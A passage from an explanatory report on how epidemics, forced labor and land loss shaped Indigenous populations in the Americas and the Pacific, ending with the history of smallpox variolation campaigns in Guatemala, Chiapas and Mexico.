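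The governor of neighboring American Samoa imposed a strict quarantine on November 23, 1918, which held everyone arriving by ship for five days. It kept influenza out until 1920, and when the disease did arrive, the records show no deaths from it in a population of about 8,000. At Western Samoa's rate, at least 1,500 would have died. The two territories had the same people and language, so ancestry cannot explain the difference.

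The quarantine had to be strict to work. Fiji and Tahiti let passengers without symptoms go ashore, and lost about 5% and 19% of their people. Remoteness does little to explain why American Samoa was spared, because the pandemic reached almost every island group in the South Pacific. It is less clear why influenza was so mild when it eventually arrived. McLeod and colleagues suggest that the virus may have weakened by then, but say that good evidence is lacking. Whatever the reason, American Samoa avoided the deaths by delaying the virus for two years, without anyone there first becoming immune to it.

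Influenza keeps changing, so the gap can reappear with any new strain. *Health Challenges of the Pacific Region* reports that in the 2009 pandemic and other recent outbreaks, Indigenous Pacific Islanders were overrepresented among severe cases by a factor of two to five. In New Zealand in 2016, Māori had fewer recorded cases of seasonal influenza per 100,000 people than those of European or other descent (40 against 64), but were admitted to hospital for severe influenza at 2.5 times the rate. Either infections were more dangerous to Māori, or doctors were missing more of their mild cases.

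The 1918 flu pandemic also killed about 4,000 First Nations people in Canada, or 3.8% of them, according to *Modeling historical tuberculosis epidemics among Canadian First Nations* (Ackley, Liu and colleagues, 2015). For a time before then, tuberculosis had killed a larger share of First Nations people on the prairies every year.

### Tuberculosis on the reserves

Unlike the smallpox virus, the tuberculosis bacterium stays in the body, though most people who catch it never fall ill. Between 5% and 10% of those infected develop the disease within a year, and a similar share of the rest do so later in life, often when hunger or another illness has weakened them. A community can therefore carry tuberculosis for generations with few deaths, and then have an epidemic without any new germ arriving.

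Ackley and colleagues argue that this happened in western Canada. Bacterial genetics indicates that European fur traders brought tuberculosis to First Nations there in the 18th century, about a hundred years before the great epidemic. The disease remained rare until the 1870s and 1880s, when people moved onto crowded government reserves and suffered a severe famine. In 1886 tuberculosis killed 9.3% of the population of the Qu'Appelle Agency, a group of reserves in what is now Saskatchewan, according to Dehghani, Lan and colleagues (2018), in *Determinants of tuberculosis trends in six Indigenous populations*. Grzybowski and Allen (1999), in *Tuberculosis*, repeat an older view that prairie peoples died in such numbers because their ancestors had not been exposed to the disease, although they also say that the reserves helped spread it.

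Deaths then fell quickly, decades before any drugs existed. This is hard to explain, because living conditions did not improve much and children were moving into crowded residential schools. Ackley and colleagues fitted four versions of an epidemic model to deaths and census counts from seven communities between 1885 and 1940. The simplest version, in which everyone had the same risk throughout, could match the deaths only if the population shrank and never recovered, which did not happen. The other three fitted about equally well. In one, the famine had more than doubled the chance that a new infection would quickly turn into disease. The other two assumed inherited differences, one in how easily people became infected and the other in how often infection made them ill.

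The researchers favor the last of these explanations. In their best fit, about 60% of people began with more than five times the risk of the rest, and that share shrank as they died or had fewer children. They point out that half the families on these reserves died out within three generations. Later, nearly every schoolchild was infected but far fewer people died. Reserves that had early, severe epidemics also have less tuberculosis today. This evidence is suggestive, but nobody has found the genes, and the famine explanation fits the death records just as well. If the researchers are right, inherited resistance can spread within a lifetime or two, but only when a very large number of people die.

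Medicine brought a second decline, which reached Indigenous patients late. In 1938 Canada had 61 sanatoria, hospitals that isolated tuberculosis patients and gave them rest and good food. Grzybowski and Allen write that the government's "misguided parsimony" meant that Aboriginal patients rarely got a place in the 1930s. After protests and an investigation, more were admitted, and by the end of 1953 nearly 3,000 were in sanatoria. By then doctors also had streptomycin and isoniazid, the first effective drugs. In some Indigenous populations the number of new cases began to fall by 15% to 20% a year, enough to halve it every three to four years.

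Something similar happened in the United States after 1955, when the Public Health Service took over the Indian Health Service. *The Size and Distribution of the American Indian Population* (Snipp, 1996) describes how funding for Native health care tripled in ten years and deaths from most infectious diseases fell. But in the 1990s, American Indians still died of tuberculosis at about seven times the general rate.

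Later outcomes differed from place to place. Dehghani and colleagues followed six Indigenous populations from 1960 to 2014. The table shows the average yearly number of new tuberculosis cases per 100,000 people.

| Population | 1960–79 | 1980–99 | 2000–14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inuit of Greenland, Nunavik and Nunavut | 536 | 90 | 157 |
| Alaska Natives, First Nations in Alberta, Cree of Eeyou Istchee | 310 | 62 | 18 |
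| Canada as a whole | 26 | 8 | 5 |

In the second row, the gap with Canada as a whole narrowed steadily, from 12 times the national rate to about four. Among the Inuit, it narrowed from 21 times to 11, then widened to 31. The Inuit rate was still much lower than in the 1960s, but it had risen again while the rate in the rest of the country kept falling, so the gap was wider than when the record began.

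Stopping control programs too early may be part of the reason. Cases fell about 11 percentage points a year faster when health services were giving infants BCG, the tuberculosis vaccine, and about 10 points faster when they were finding and treating people with silent infections. Mass X-ray screening made no clear difference. Dehghani and colleagues allowed for infant mortality and smoking, but programs often started at the same time as other improvements, so these estimates may overstate the programs' effects.

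The gap remains wide in both countries. In 2017 the tuberculosis rate among First Nations people was 34 times the rate among non-Indigenous people born in Canada, according to *Exploration of inter-jurisdictional TB programming and mobility in a Canadian First Nation*. In the United States in 2024, American Indians and Alaska Natives had 4.6 cases per 100,000, more than 11 times the rate of 0.4 among White people, according to CDC's *Executive Commentary*. Both American rates are very low by historical standards.

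### COVID-19

COVID-19 was new to everyone, but it killed Native Americans at much higher rates than White Americans. *Life Expectancy Loss among Native Americans During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Goldman and Andrasfay, 2022) uses death certificates to count 4,265 COVID-19 deaths among American Indians and Alaska Natives in 2020 and 4,615 in 2021. The true numbers are probably about a third higher, because the certificates often give the wrong race. In 2020, young and middle-aged Native adults died of COVID-19 at ten or more times the White rate, and those over 75 died at about twice the White rate.

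*COVID-19 Incidence and Mortality Among American Indian/Alaska Native and White Persons* helps to show where the difference came from, using Montana data from March to November 2020, before there was a vaccine. Among people under 65, the Native death rate was 12.5 times the White rate, but the rate of recorded infection was only 2.2 times as high. Among those with recorded infections, Native patients were about six times as likely to die (about 1.4% against 0.2%), though some of that difference could reflect mild Native cases that nobody tested. Goldman and Andrasfay point to diabetes and other chronic illness, poverty, crowded homes and underfunded health care, which raise the risk both of catching the virus and of dying from it.

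Native life expectancy fell from 71.8 years in 2019 to 67.3 in 2020, and then to 65.4 in 2021, despite a vaccination campaign that should have closed much of the gap with White people. Native communities had a steady supply of doses, respected elders got their shots publicly, and uptake was higher from the start than in any other racial or ethnic group. The death rate of younger Native adults did fall relative to that of White people, to four or five times the White rate in 2021, but probably in part because White death rates rose.

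Goldman and Andrasfay think more people would have died without the vaccine, and they offer several reasons why it did not prevent more deaths. January and February 2021 were among the deadliest months of the pandemic, and hardly anyone outside health care had been vaccinated by then. Deaths from drug overdoses and chronic disease, which a COVID-19 vaccine could not prevent, had also risen. Later in the year, the Delta and Omicron variants partly evaded the immunity people had gained from vaccination or infection. By then the Native population, which had led the country in first doses, was relatively slow to get boosters.

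## How long did indigenous populations take to recover?

Even when each epidemic killed fewer people, a population could recover only if births outnumbered deaths from all causes for many years. Growth took about a century to resume in central Mexico after the Spanish conquest, about two centuries in Peru, and nearly four north of Mexico. But most of the Brazilian societies that survived contact in the 20th century were growing again within a decade.

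### When the decline stopped

Newson, in *Indian Population Patterns in Colonial Spanish America* (1985), compared when Indigenous populations declined and recovered across the Spanish colonies. By the end of colonial rule, every Indigenous group in contact with Europeans was less than half its former size, and some had died out. The groups that had begun to recover lived mainly in the highlands of Mexico, Central America and the Andes, where large farming societies had existed before the conquest. In much of Colombia and Chile, numbers were apparently still falling.

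The indigenous population north of Mexico reached its low point around 1900. In *Native American Demographic and Tribal Survival into the Twenty-first Century*, Thornton (2005) estimates that it was then perhaps 375,000, and certainly no more than half a million. About 250,000 of these people lived in the United States.

| Region | When numbers stopped falling | Time since conquest or first contact |
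|---|---|---|
| Central Mexico | 1620s–1630s | about 100 years |
| Highland Central America | 1675–1700 | 150 to 175 years |
| Bolivian highlands | 1720s, in some villages after 1750 | about 190 years or more |
| Peru | 1725–1750 | about 200 years |
| North of Mexico | around 1900 | nearly 400 years |

Ecuador is hard to place in the table because its recorded population rose from the 1590s, fell sharply in the 1680s and rose again after 1700. The first increase may not have been real, since officials were getting better at registering taxpayers and people were moving in.

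Peru's Indigenous population was growing for several decades before Spanish rule ended. Newson's 1985 paper dates the recovery of the central Andes to the second half of the 18th century, and Newson's 1993 paper gives the same date for Peru. *Peruvian Population Census of 1725-1740* also supports the 1985 paper, because the viceroy's government ordered that census after a major epidemic, when the population was at its lowest. The 1993 paper opens by stating, with a citation to the 1985 paper, that the Andean population declined throughout the colonial period, but this is probably too sweeping.

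Even where growth began early, it was slow. In the bishoprics of Mexico, Puebla and Michoacán, the Indigenous population grew by 20% in the second half of the 17th century. That is 0.37% a year, a rate at which a population doubles in about 190 years.

### Recovery to what level?

Historians know how small indigenous populations became much better than how large they were before colonization. Sherburne Cook and Woodrow Borah estimated that central Mexico had about 25 million people in 1519, working back from the Suma de Visitas, a Spanish survey from around 1550 of what each town owed in tribute. The historian Jackson (2024) calls this "fuzzy math". The officials were interested in taxes rather than population, and they counted taxpayers in categories that nobody can now convert into a reliable total. Other scholars estimate less than half as many people. The population fell to about 1 million,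 a loss of 96% if it started at 25 million and 90% if it started at 10 million.

Estimates of Hispaniola's original population range from 60,000 to 8 million. About 30,000 people remained 25 years after the Spanish arrived, so the island had lost between half and nearly all of its people.

Henry Dobyns, who proposed the highest totals for the Americas, started from the number of survivors. He used death rates from well-documented later epidemics to argue that populations had typically fallen to a twentieth or a twenty-fifth of their original size, then multiplied the number of survivors by 20 or 25. Because this method assumes a death rate, its estimates can't serve as evidence of how deadly the epidemics were. Some diseases also traveled ahead of the Europeans. Where that happened, the first written counts leave out people who had already died, but researchers disagree about how often it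 did. Newson adds that people's views of colonial rule have influenced their estimates.

The date of recovery depends heavily on which estimate of the original population is used. An old estimate by James Mooney put the population north of Mexico at 1.15 million when Europeans arrived. It had returned to that level by 1980, when the US census alone counted 1.37 million American Indians. Thornton's own estimate is slightly more than 7 million, which the population had still not reached in 2000. The United States, Canada and Greenland then had between 3.5 million and 5.5 million Native people, depending on who counts as Native.

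The same is true of Peru. Gootenberg's *Population and Ethnicity in Early Republican Peru* gives totals of 1,076,000 inhabitants in 1791 and 2,699,000 in 1876, with the warning that all figures for this period are wrong to some degree. Although these totals include people who were not Indigenous, the 1876 figure is only about equal to the lowest estimates of the pre-conquest population, 2.2 to 3 million, and less than a third of a middling estimate of 9 million.

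Some of the recovery in the United States came from people changing how they described themselves. Since 1960 Americans have chosen their own race on the census form. Thornton attributes about 25% of the growth in the American Indian population in the 1960s, 60% in the 1970s and 35% in the 1980s to people who had not identified as Indian before. Together, they account for a little over 40% of the increase from 524,000 in 1960 to 1.9 million in 1990. The rest was real growth, helped by longer lives and high birth rates. As of 1980, married American Indian women aged 35 to 44 had given birth to an average of 3.6 children, compared with 2.8 for all married American women of that age.

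### Fast recovery in Brazil

The best evidence of how quickly a population can recover comes from Brazil. *Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America* (Hamilton, Walker and Kesler, 2014) compiles censuses of 238 surviving Indigenous societies. Of these, 24 were counted at the time of contact and at least once more in the next 20 years. These groups shrank by 43% on average and reached their lowest counts an average of 8.6 years after contact. More than ten years after contact, the median growth rate was 4% a year, among the fastest ever recorded in a human population.

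A group that has lost 43% of its people has 57% left. If it then grows at 4% a year, it regains its former size in ln(1/0.57) ÷ ln(1.04), or about 14 years. With the 8.6 years of decline included, the group would return to its size at contact after about 23 years. Hamilton and colleagues also fitted a curve to the growth rates, and it levels off at 2.8% a year. At that rate, the regrowth takes about 20 years instead of 14.

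But many groups had already shrunk to less than a fifth of their former size before peaceful contact began. If such a group then lost another 43%, it would need to grow almost tenfold to regain its original size. This would take 58 years at 4% annual growth and 82 years at 2.8%.

These figures also describe only the survivors. About three-quarters of Brazil's known Indigenous societies have died out. Among the surviving groups, the median low point was 108 people. In simulations by Hamilton and colleagues, a group of two people at contact had a 98% chance of dying out within a century, while groups of more than 500 almost never did, though a few real groups recovered from fewer than ten people. Some of the growth came from immigration or from one group absorbing another, so 4% is probably too high for births alone.

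The table shows how long a population takes to regain its former size at different growth rates. The last row uses the rate from the Mexican bishoprics.

| Growth per year | After losing 43% | After losing 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 14 years | 59 years |
| 2.8% | 20 years | 83 years |
| 1% | 56 years | 231 years |
| 0.37% | about 150 years | about 630 years |

The size of the losses only partly explains why recovery took longer elsewhere. Even a population that had lost 90% of its people could have recovered within a long lifetime if it had grown as fast as the Brazilian groups. Mexico's population grew about a tenth as fast, and Peru's kept shrinking for two centuries.

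The Brazilian data offer little evidence that better medicine explains the difference. Hamilton and colleagues found that groups contacted later, or living closer to roads and towns, did not recover noticeably faster, though they caution that medical care may have helped in ways these rough measures miss. They also think that most of the groups had far more land than their reduced numbers needed, an advantage many colonial populations lacked.

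### Could repeated epidemics have prevented recovery?

Smallpox kept coming back. Snipp's *Smallpox epidemics among American Indians* lists outbreaks in northeastern North America in 1639 and 1649–1650, which left indigenous populations hardly any time to recover between them.

Researchers used to concentrate on how many people each epidemic killed, but Warren, Thornton and Miller (1994), in *American Indian Population Recovery Following Smallpox Epidemics*, simulated what happened to the population afterward. They argue that the decline could be larger or smaller than the death rate suggests, because it also depended on the ages of the dead and on later births. An epidemic that kills young adults reduces births immediately, while one that kills mostly small children and old people leaves the parents alive to have more children. Survivors also need time to find new partners, and in a small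 community there may be nobody custom allows them to marry. In Huánuco in Peru, the average family shrank from about six people before contact to 2.5 in 1560.

The birth and fatality rates in the earlier smallpox table (3.5% and 30%) give a rough estimate of how many people smallpox alone could have killed. If every child eventually catches it once, smallpox kills an average of about 1% of the population per year after the first epidemic (0.30 × 3.5%), whether it returns every ten years or every fifty. With the 39% fatality rate that Elderd and colleagues estimated for the mission outbreaks, it kills 1.4% per year.

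A population that would otherwise grow by 2.8% a year would still grow by 1.4% to 1.8% a year despite smallpox, doubling every 40 to 50 years, so smallpox alone could not have kept it shrinking for a century. But a population that would otherwise grow by only 1% a year would stop growing or shrink. The calculation leaves out deaths from hunger and lost births, and smallpox was only one of many new diseases. Together with measles, typhus and plague, it could probably have stopped even a fast-growing population from recovering.

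The Jesuit missions among the Guaraní, in and around what is now Paraguay, show how this could happen. According to Jackson, their populations were too small for smallpox to become endemic, so a major epidemic struck roughly once a generation. Despite an epidemic in 1718, the missions had grown to a record 141,182 people by 1732. By the end of 1740 only 73,910 were left, a fall of 48%. If the population then grew 2.8% a year, it would take 23 years to return to its 1732 level, and by then another epidemic would be due.

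Smallpox was only one cause of that fall. The missions also had years of poor harvests, and thousands of their men were serving in the militia in unhealthy camps. Hungry families left to look for food. The Jesuits reported that 8,022 people fled in 1735, so some of the people missing in 1740 had left rather than died.

In the Yucay Valley, in the old heartland of the Inca empire, the population began to recover, but the recovery failed. In 1569 the parish priest recorded the men, women and children in more than 800 households. Covey, Childs and Kippen (2011), in *Dynamics of indigenous demographic fluctuations*, used his list to reconstruct the previous decades. There were few children aged 10 to 14, which suggests that the years around their birth had been bad. But there were many children under ten, and women were having enough daughters for the population to grow, less than 40 years after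 the Spanish arrived.

Instead, the population of the area fell by about 40% between the 1570s and 1600. Southern Methodist University's summary of the research, *440-year-old document sheds new light on native population decline under Spanish colonial*, explains how the timing of epidemics made the decline worse. New epidemics struck in the late 1580s, just as the small group born in the 1550s reached the age when people had most of their children. There were few parents, and the epidemics killed many of their children. Disease struck again around 1614, when the surviving children were having children of their own.

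Colonial officials were generally unwilling to lower their tax and labor demands as the population shrank. They mostly counted working-age men, so they probably did not notice a missing generation of children until those children would have reached working age. The remaining adults then had to meet demands set for a larger community. Covey and colleagues blame both recurring epidemics and this inflexible administration. Their evidence can't show which did more harm, and the surveyed households may not have been typical, since they did not owe tribute. But the survey shows that the valley's population could still grow a generation after the conquest.

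### Forced labor and lost land

Mexico and Peru both had repeated epidemics, but Mexico's population began to recover more than a century earlier. One likely reason is how the Spanish recruited workers. In both places, they required each Indigenous community to send some of its adults to work for fixed periods at fixed wages. But Mexican employers who were short of workers began to offer higher pay to people who chose to work for them, and by the mid-17th century most labor there was voluntary.

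In the Andes, forced labor lasted much longer. From the 1570s the mita system sent about 13,500 men a year to the silver mines of Potosí, in what is now Bolivia. Communities spread over 800 miles each had to supply a seventh of their taxpayers. Men carried heavy loads of ore up ladders hundreds of feet high, and accidents killed several hundred a year. In 1609 an observer wrote that the population of the districts supplying the mines had fallen to a half or a third of its 1581 level. At the end of the 18th century the mita still supplied most of the workers at Potosí, although by then it sent only 3,000 men a year.

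Many of the people missing from those districts had moved away rather than died. A man who moved to another village was legally exempt from the mita and in practice paid no tribute, so he had good reason to leave. Newson thinks this flight reduced the population more than the accidents did, because it separated couples and lowered the birth rate. Evidence from Ecuador's textile workshops supports this view. Conditions there were terrible, but the workshops were in Indigenous communities, so workers could live with their families and tend their fields. These communities survived better than those that sent people to do easier work far away.

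Forced labor probably delayed the Andean recovery, but nobody can say by how many decades. Comparing Peru with Mexico doesn't isolate its effect, because Mexico's population started growing in the 1620s and 1630s, before free labor became the norm there. The population collapse also helped bring about free labor, because it left employers competing for workers. Disease could explain part of the difference between Mexico and Peru as well. Mountains slowed the spread of infections in the Andes, which may have reduced the early losses there, but isolated valleys would also have taken longer to reach the stage at which most people caught a disease in childhood.

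Communities also lost land, especially near towns and mines and where sugar or cacao grew well. Some sold fields to pay their tribute, and others lost crops to Spanish cattle. It is uncertain whether people ate worse as a result. Some historians think diets remained adequate because Indigenous families began raising chickens and cattle themselves. But people doing heavy work in a cold climate needed more food than before, and those who had lost their land had to earn wages to buy food.

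### Why some Mexican towns recovered and others disappeared

Regional totals don't show what happened to particular communities. *Pandemic Spikes and Broken Spears* (Diaz-Cayeros, Espinosa-Balbuena and Jha, 2022) traces 1,093 settlements in central Mexico from 1548 to 1790.

| Year | Average population of the 1,093 settlements | Total population of the whole region |
|---|---|---|
| 1548 | 2,377 | 2.47 million |
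| 1570 | 430 | 0.45 million |
| 1646 | 128 | 0.25 million |
| 1790 | 712 | 1.94 million |

By 1790 the region had regained nearly 80% of its 1548 population, but the original settlements had regained only 30%. More than a third of them had disappeared, and only 13% were larger than in 1548. Much of the growth was in new settlements. The figures for 1790 also include Spanish towns, so the Indigenous recovery was smaller than the regional total suggests.

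The 1646 figures are too low because Diaz-Cayeros and colleagues count a settlement as one person when a source mentions it but gives no population. Texcoco, the largest settlement in 1548 with 64,589 people, is counted this way. The 1548 figures come mainly from the Suma de Visitas, which Jackson considers unreliable for estimating population, and they describe a region that had already been through a generation of war and epidemics. It is much easier to establish whether a settlement still existed in 1790, so the results on survival are more trustworthy than those on size.

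A settlement's survival depended partly on what it produced. Some Mexican communities raised cochineal, an insect that yields a red dye for which Europeans paid high prices. The insects were fragile and needed constant skilled care. Foreign spies failed to establish them overseas and the Spanish failed to raise them on plantations, so production stayed in Indigenous hands. Compared with similar settlements, those that produced cochineal at the time of the conquest had about a fifth of the risk of disappearing in any given year. They were also 13 percentage points more likely to exist in 1790, and had larger populations.

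Other valuable products helped less. Settlements that had produced cacao or gold were no larger in 1790 than similar places that had not. Europeans could grow cacao in other colonies, and they could seize gold mines and force people to work in them. Settlements that had supplied quetzal feathers, which Aztec nobles prized but Europeans hardly wanted, disappeared at about six times the usual rate, though that figure is rough because very few settlements produced them.

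Epidemics alone don't easily explain this pattern. Diaz-Cayeros and colleagues compared settlements with similar starting populations, climates and suitability for four diseases, and those with cochineal still fared better. Income from a product that was hard to take away seems to have helped communities survive. However, cochineal does best in particular dry microclimates, which may have been healthier in ways the comparison didn't account for. The study also doesn't measure forced labor or lost land directly, so it can't show how many more settlements would have survived under lighter demands.

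The effect of disease is also hard to isolate. Settlements in places well suited to typhus were about three times as likely to disappear in any given year, but many of them were near the coast, where populations collapsed in general. Once the researchers accounted for distance from the coast and access to markets, the effect of typhus vanished. They also found that some settlements disappeared while their neighbors in the same province survived. Those neighbors would have faced much the same diseases, so the difference probably had more to do with how people made a living and how much of their earnings they could keep.

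## What did variolation do before there was a vaccine?

By the 18th century the Indigenous population of Mexico was growing again, but smallpox still came back about once a generation. Variolation was a much safer way to become immune than catching the disease. But it gave people real smallpox, which they could pass on, so a careless campaign could start an epidemic.

### The procedure and its two costs

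Variolation, then called inoculation, meant putting pus from a smallpox patient, preferably one with a mild case, into a small cut in a healthy person's skin. About a week later the inoculated person fell ill, usually with a milder fever and fewer sores than someone who had breathed in the virus. The usual explanation is that the virus multiplied first in the skin around the cut, which gave the immune system time to respond before the infection spread through the body.

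The choice of patients also made the procedure look safer. Official Mexican instructions from 1797, summarized in *La epidemia de viruela de 1796-1797 en Oaxaca (México)* (Aguilera-Núñez, 2023), recommended choosing healthy, robust children who were not teething. Such children would probably have survived natural smallpox more often than average.

In its early years in Europe, variolation killed about 2% of patients, while natural smallpox killed 20% to 30% of those who caught it. At these rates, variolation reduced a person's risk of death only if their chance of catching smallpox was above about 7% to 10%. The mathematician Jean d'Alembert objected in the 1760s that parents might reasonably refuse to put a child in danger now for an uncertain benefit later, according to *Fire with Fire* (Bennett, 2020).

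The danger to other people could be much greater. The table applies the earlier epidemic model, with an R0 of 5, to a village of 1,000 people who have never had smallpox. It assumes that variolated people are as infectious as other patients.

| What happens | Deaths from variolation | Deaths from natural smallpox |
|---|---|---|
| Smallpox arrives and nobody undergoes variolation | 0 | 200–300 |
| Everyone undergoes variolation at once | 20 | 0 |
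| 100 people undergo it in isolation, and smallpox never arrives | 2 | 0 |
| 100 people undergo it and mix with everyone else | 2 | 180–270 |

The English physician Thomas Dimsdale therefore supported "general" inoculation of a whole community but opposed "partial" inoculation of a few people in a crowded city. In 1764 Daniel Sutton, who ran a family inoculation business, ended an outbreak in the Essex town of Maldon by inoculating 487 people in one day. In London, where people were inoculated one by one, smallpox deaths rose from the 1760s, both in number and as a share of all deaths. Some observers blamed variolation, though unprotected people were also moving to the city.

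Doctors made variolation safer for patients by making shallower cuts and no longer bleeding and purging them beforehand. One American doctor reported that the death rate had fallen from one in 100 to about one in 800. These changes did nothing to stop patients from infecting their neighbors.

### How variolation reached the Americas

People in Asia and Africa used variolation long before Europeans did. In China they inhaled dried scabs, and in parts of Africa they put pus into a wound (Guillén Villafuerte, 2022, *La epidemia de viruela de 1794-1795 en Chiapas y Guatemala*). Western Europeans learned from people in the Ottoman Empire to variolate through a cut, and English doctors began testing the method in the 1720s. Boston's first trials, in 1721, owed much to Onesimus, an enslaved West African man who had described the procedure to the minister Cotton Mather.

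Many of the first patients in the Americas were enslaved and had little say in whether they were variolated. On Antigua in 1758, a doctor oversaw the variolation of 270 to 300 enslaved people, two of whom died. Bennett points out that treating such groups let surgeons test cheaper and simpler versions of the procedure.

The earliest report of variolation in an Indigenous community concerns a Carmelite mission at the mouth of the Amazon. The French naturalist Charles-Marie de La Condamine heard in 1743 that the mission had used variolation successfully about 15 years before. His secondhand account is too limited to show how many people variolation saved. The records from Guatemala and Mexico are much better.

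### Guatemala and Chiapas

In 1780 smallpox reached Nueva Guatemala, the capital of a Spanish territory that covered Central America and what is now the Mexican state of Chiapas. José Flores, a professor of medicine, got permission to offer variolation there as long as he forced nobody to accept it. *Epidemics, indigenous communities, and public health in the COVID-19 era* (Few, 2020) reports that by late August he had treated 200 people, one of whom, a girl, developed a fever and died. By then, 8,667 residents had smallpox. The paper attributes a dramatic improvement in survival in the capital to variolation, quarantine and attention to food supplies. But so few people were variolated that most of the improvement probably came from the other measures.

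Little of this help reached the Maya highlands. In the town of Nebaj, a friar knelt to hear the confessions of people dying five or six to a room. In the heavily Maya districts of Chiapas, 9,943 people died.

When smallpox returned in 1794, Flores was the territory's chief medical officer and wrote a manual for use in Maya towns. Parents had said that the surgeon's lancet would kill their children, so Flores suggested using the obsidian blades with which Maya healers already drew blood. The manual also described raising a blister with a poultice and putting the smallpox pus there. According to Few, this method came from a Maya remedy made from beetles, but Guillén Villafuerte doubts that many villages used it, because it required too many materials. Priests proposed people to variolate the villagers, and some Maya healers learned the procedure. In the province of Totonicapán, a woman held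 a newly variolated child up to the mountains, burned incense and asked the hills for the child's health, then went into the church to pray to the town's saint.

Between November 1794 and January 1795, 10,440 people in Chiapas underwent variolation, most of them children born since the last epidemic. Of these, 221 (2.1%) died. Coverage varied between parishes, according to Guillén Villafuerte's figures.

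| Parish | Underwent variolation | Caught natural smallpox | Share of population killed by it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ocosingo | 44% | 6% | 1.5% |
| El Sagrario (Ciudad Real) | 40% | 7% | 0.6% |
| Comitán | 32% | 20% | 5.0% |
| San Bartolomé | 16% | 44% | 7.4% |
| Huixtán | 9% | 39% | 10.2% |
| Cancuc | 0% | 20% | 11.9% |
| Teopisca | 0% | 58% | 14.5% |

In Teopisca, natural smallpox killed 345 of the 1,380 people who caught it, or 25%. Variolation was about 12 times safer than catching smallpox, much as it was in Europe. In Ocosingo, an epidemic 14 years earlier had left most adults immune, so the 44% of the population who were treated probably included nearly everyone who could still catch the disease.

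The table may exaggerate the benefit, because a parish where smallpox had already infected most of the children had fewer left to variolate. Variolating only some children also endangered the rest. The intendant, the royal governor of Chiapas, admitted that variolated children had mixed with others and infected them. He called what they caught "the good smallpox", but a child infected this way faced the ordinary risk of dying from smallpox.

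The intendant, who hoped for a promotion, boasted that the epidemic had killed only a third as many people as in 1780. Guillén Villafuerte checked his report against local records, found no discrepancies, and put the total at 3,400 deaths or more. But the comparison with 1780 overstates the effect of variolation, because that epidemic came 20 years after the previous one, when more people were susceptible. In the earlier model, an epidemic kills about 9% of the population after a 14-year gap and 14% after a 20-year gap. The shorter gap alone would have reduced deaths from 9,943 to about 6,600. Variolation, perhaps with some help from quarantine, may then have prevented about half of those.

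### Refusal and force

Flores told officials not to use violence or frighten people, but some of them did both. In Santa Eulalia, in the Guatemalan highlands, officials variolated about two-thirds of the residents. The rest caught natural smallpox, and a quarter of that group died. When people in nearby San Mateo Ixtatán refused the procedure, the provincial governor ordered soldiers to destroy their steam baths. Maya families used the baths to treat illness, but officials believed the baths spread it.

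According to Few, force had some success at first but made people more distrustful over the next decade, when measles and typhus struck as well. Some towns refused all treatment, and in others the residents fled into the forest when they heard that a medical team was coming. One official reported in 1795 that 2,000 armed and weeping people had threatened revenge if their children died.

In Ciudad Real, the capital of Chiapas, whole neighborhoods refused variolation, and both Indigenous people and ladinos (here, mostly Spanish-speaking people of mixed descent) lived in them. Guillén Villafuerte therefore questions the view, common among historians, that Indigenous people opposed it most. Parents had good reason to hesitate, since the procedure killed about one patient in 50.

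### Mexico

Mexico City's first attempt at variolation, in 1779, failed. The viceroy and city officials supported a trial by Esteban Morel, a French doctor who had overseen about 8,000 variolations in Guadeloupe. Ramírez recounts in *Enlightened Immunity* that Morel treated six Indigenous children in a makeshift clinic in his home and eight Spanish children in their own houses. These cases went well, but ten other patients died of smallpox in one week while preparing for the procedure. Rumors of deaths and amputations spread, the beds reserved at a hospital stayed empty, and the city council lost interest.

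The Spanish Crown then chose isolation over variolation. Its 1785 program, based on the work of a surgeon who considered variolation too dangerous, required officials to move patients to buildings outside town and close the roads. In Oaxaca, in southern Mexico, isolation angered people more than variolation did. One village's infirmary took in sick children but had no plan for feeding those still nursing until two widows volunteering there asked who would give them milk.

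In 1796 a weaver from Teotitlán del Valle, a Zapotec town in Oaxaca, came home from a trading journey with a son who had smallpox. Officials jailed the father, according to *Like Herod's Massacre* (Ramírez, 2015). They also closed the roads, stopped farmers from tending their fields and took sick children to a hospital. Jacinta Zárate, a 65-year-old trader, scolded parents for letting their children go. When the first patient died in the hospital, a crowd demanded burial in the churchyard instead of the new cemetery outside town, and the authorities gave in.

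The local administrator turned to variolation the following February. Participation had to be voluntary under the rules, but he offered churchyard burial for smallpox victims to persuade parents to accept it. Of the 410 people who were variolated, nine (2.2%) died. He had estimated the previous autumn that 483 people in the town could still catch smallpox, so the campaign probably reached most of them. Ramírez writes that the viceroy's government endorsed variolation after months of unrest in Oaxaca. Indigenous protest thus helped replace a policy of taking sick children away with one that many parents found easier to accept.

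Not everyone accepted variolation. On the Isthmus of Tehuantepec, Zapotec communities agreed to it, while Mixe and Zoque communities, which had less contact with the Spanish, refused. In Jonacatepec, south of Mexico City, a landowner paid a surgeon to treat more than 300 people on two estates, including people he enslaved. *Los alcances de la inoculación y el impacto de la viruela* (Molina del Villar, 2019) finds less illness and death there than in the surrounding Indigenous villages, which had refused. Some of the estate workers may have had no real choice. In Mexico City, only the small upper class accepted the procedure in 1797, according to the publisher's summary of Donald Cooper's *Epidemic Disease in Mexico City, 1761–1813*.

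Across Mexico and Chiapas, officials and doctors carried out at least 70,000 variolations in the 1790s. McCaa (1998), in *Inoculation*, thinks this was probably one of the largest variolation campaigns anywhere in so short a time. In the northern city of Durango, 39 of 3,824 variolated people died, compared with 63 of the 478 who caught smallpox naturally.

Coverage mattered as much in Mexico as it did in Chiapas. In the city of Guanajuato, 11,015 children were variolated, and they made up almost four-fifths of all smallpox cases, which leaves about 3,000 natural cases. The surrounding countryside had almost the same number of variolations, 11,104, but these were only a fifth of all cases, so about 44,000 people there caught smallpox naturally. McCaa asks whether such campaigns protected people or spread the disease. In the city they clearly seem to have protected people. The rural figures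 don't show which happened there, because nobody recorded how many people caught smallpox from a variolated neighbor.

### Where it never arrived

Variolation removed about nine-tenths of the danger of smallpox for a patient, but much less for Indigenous peoples as a whole. Mexico had five to six million inhabitants in the 1790s. If births equaled 3.5% of the population a year, almost half of the inhabitants had been born since the epidemic of 1779, and they most needed protection. So 70,000 variolations would have reached only about 3% of them.

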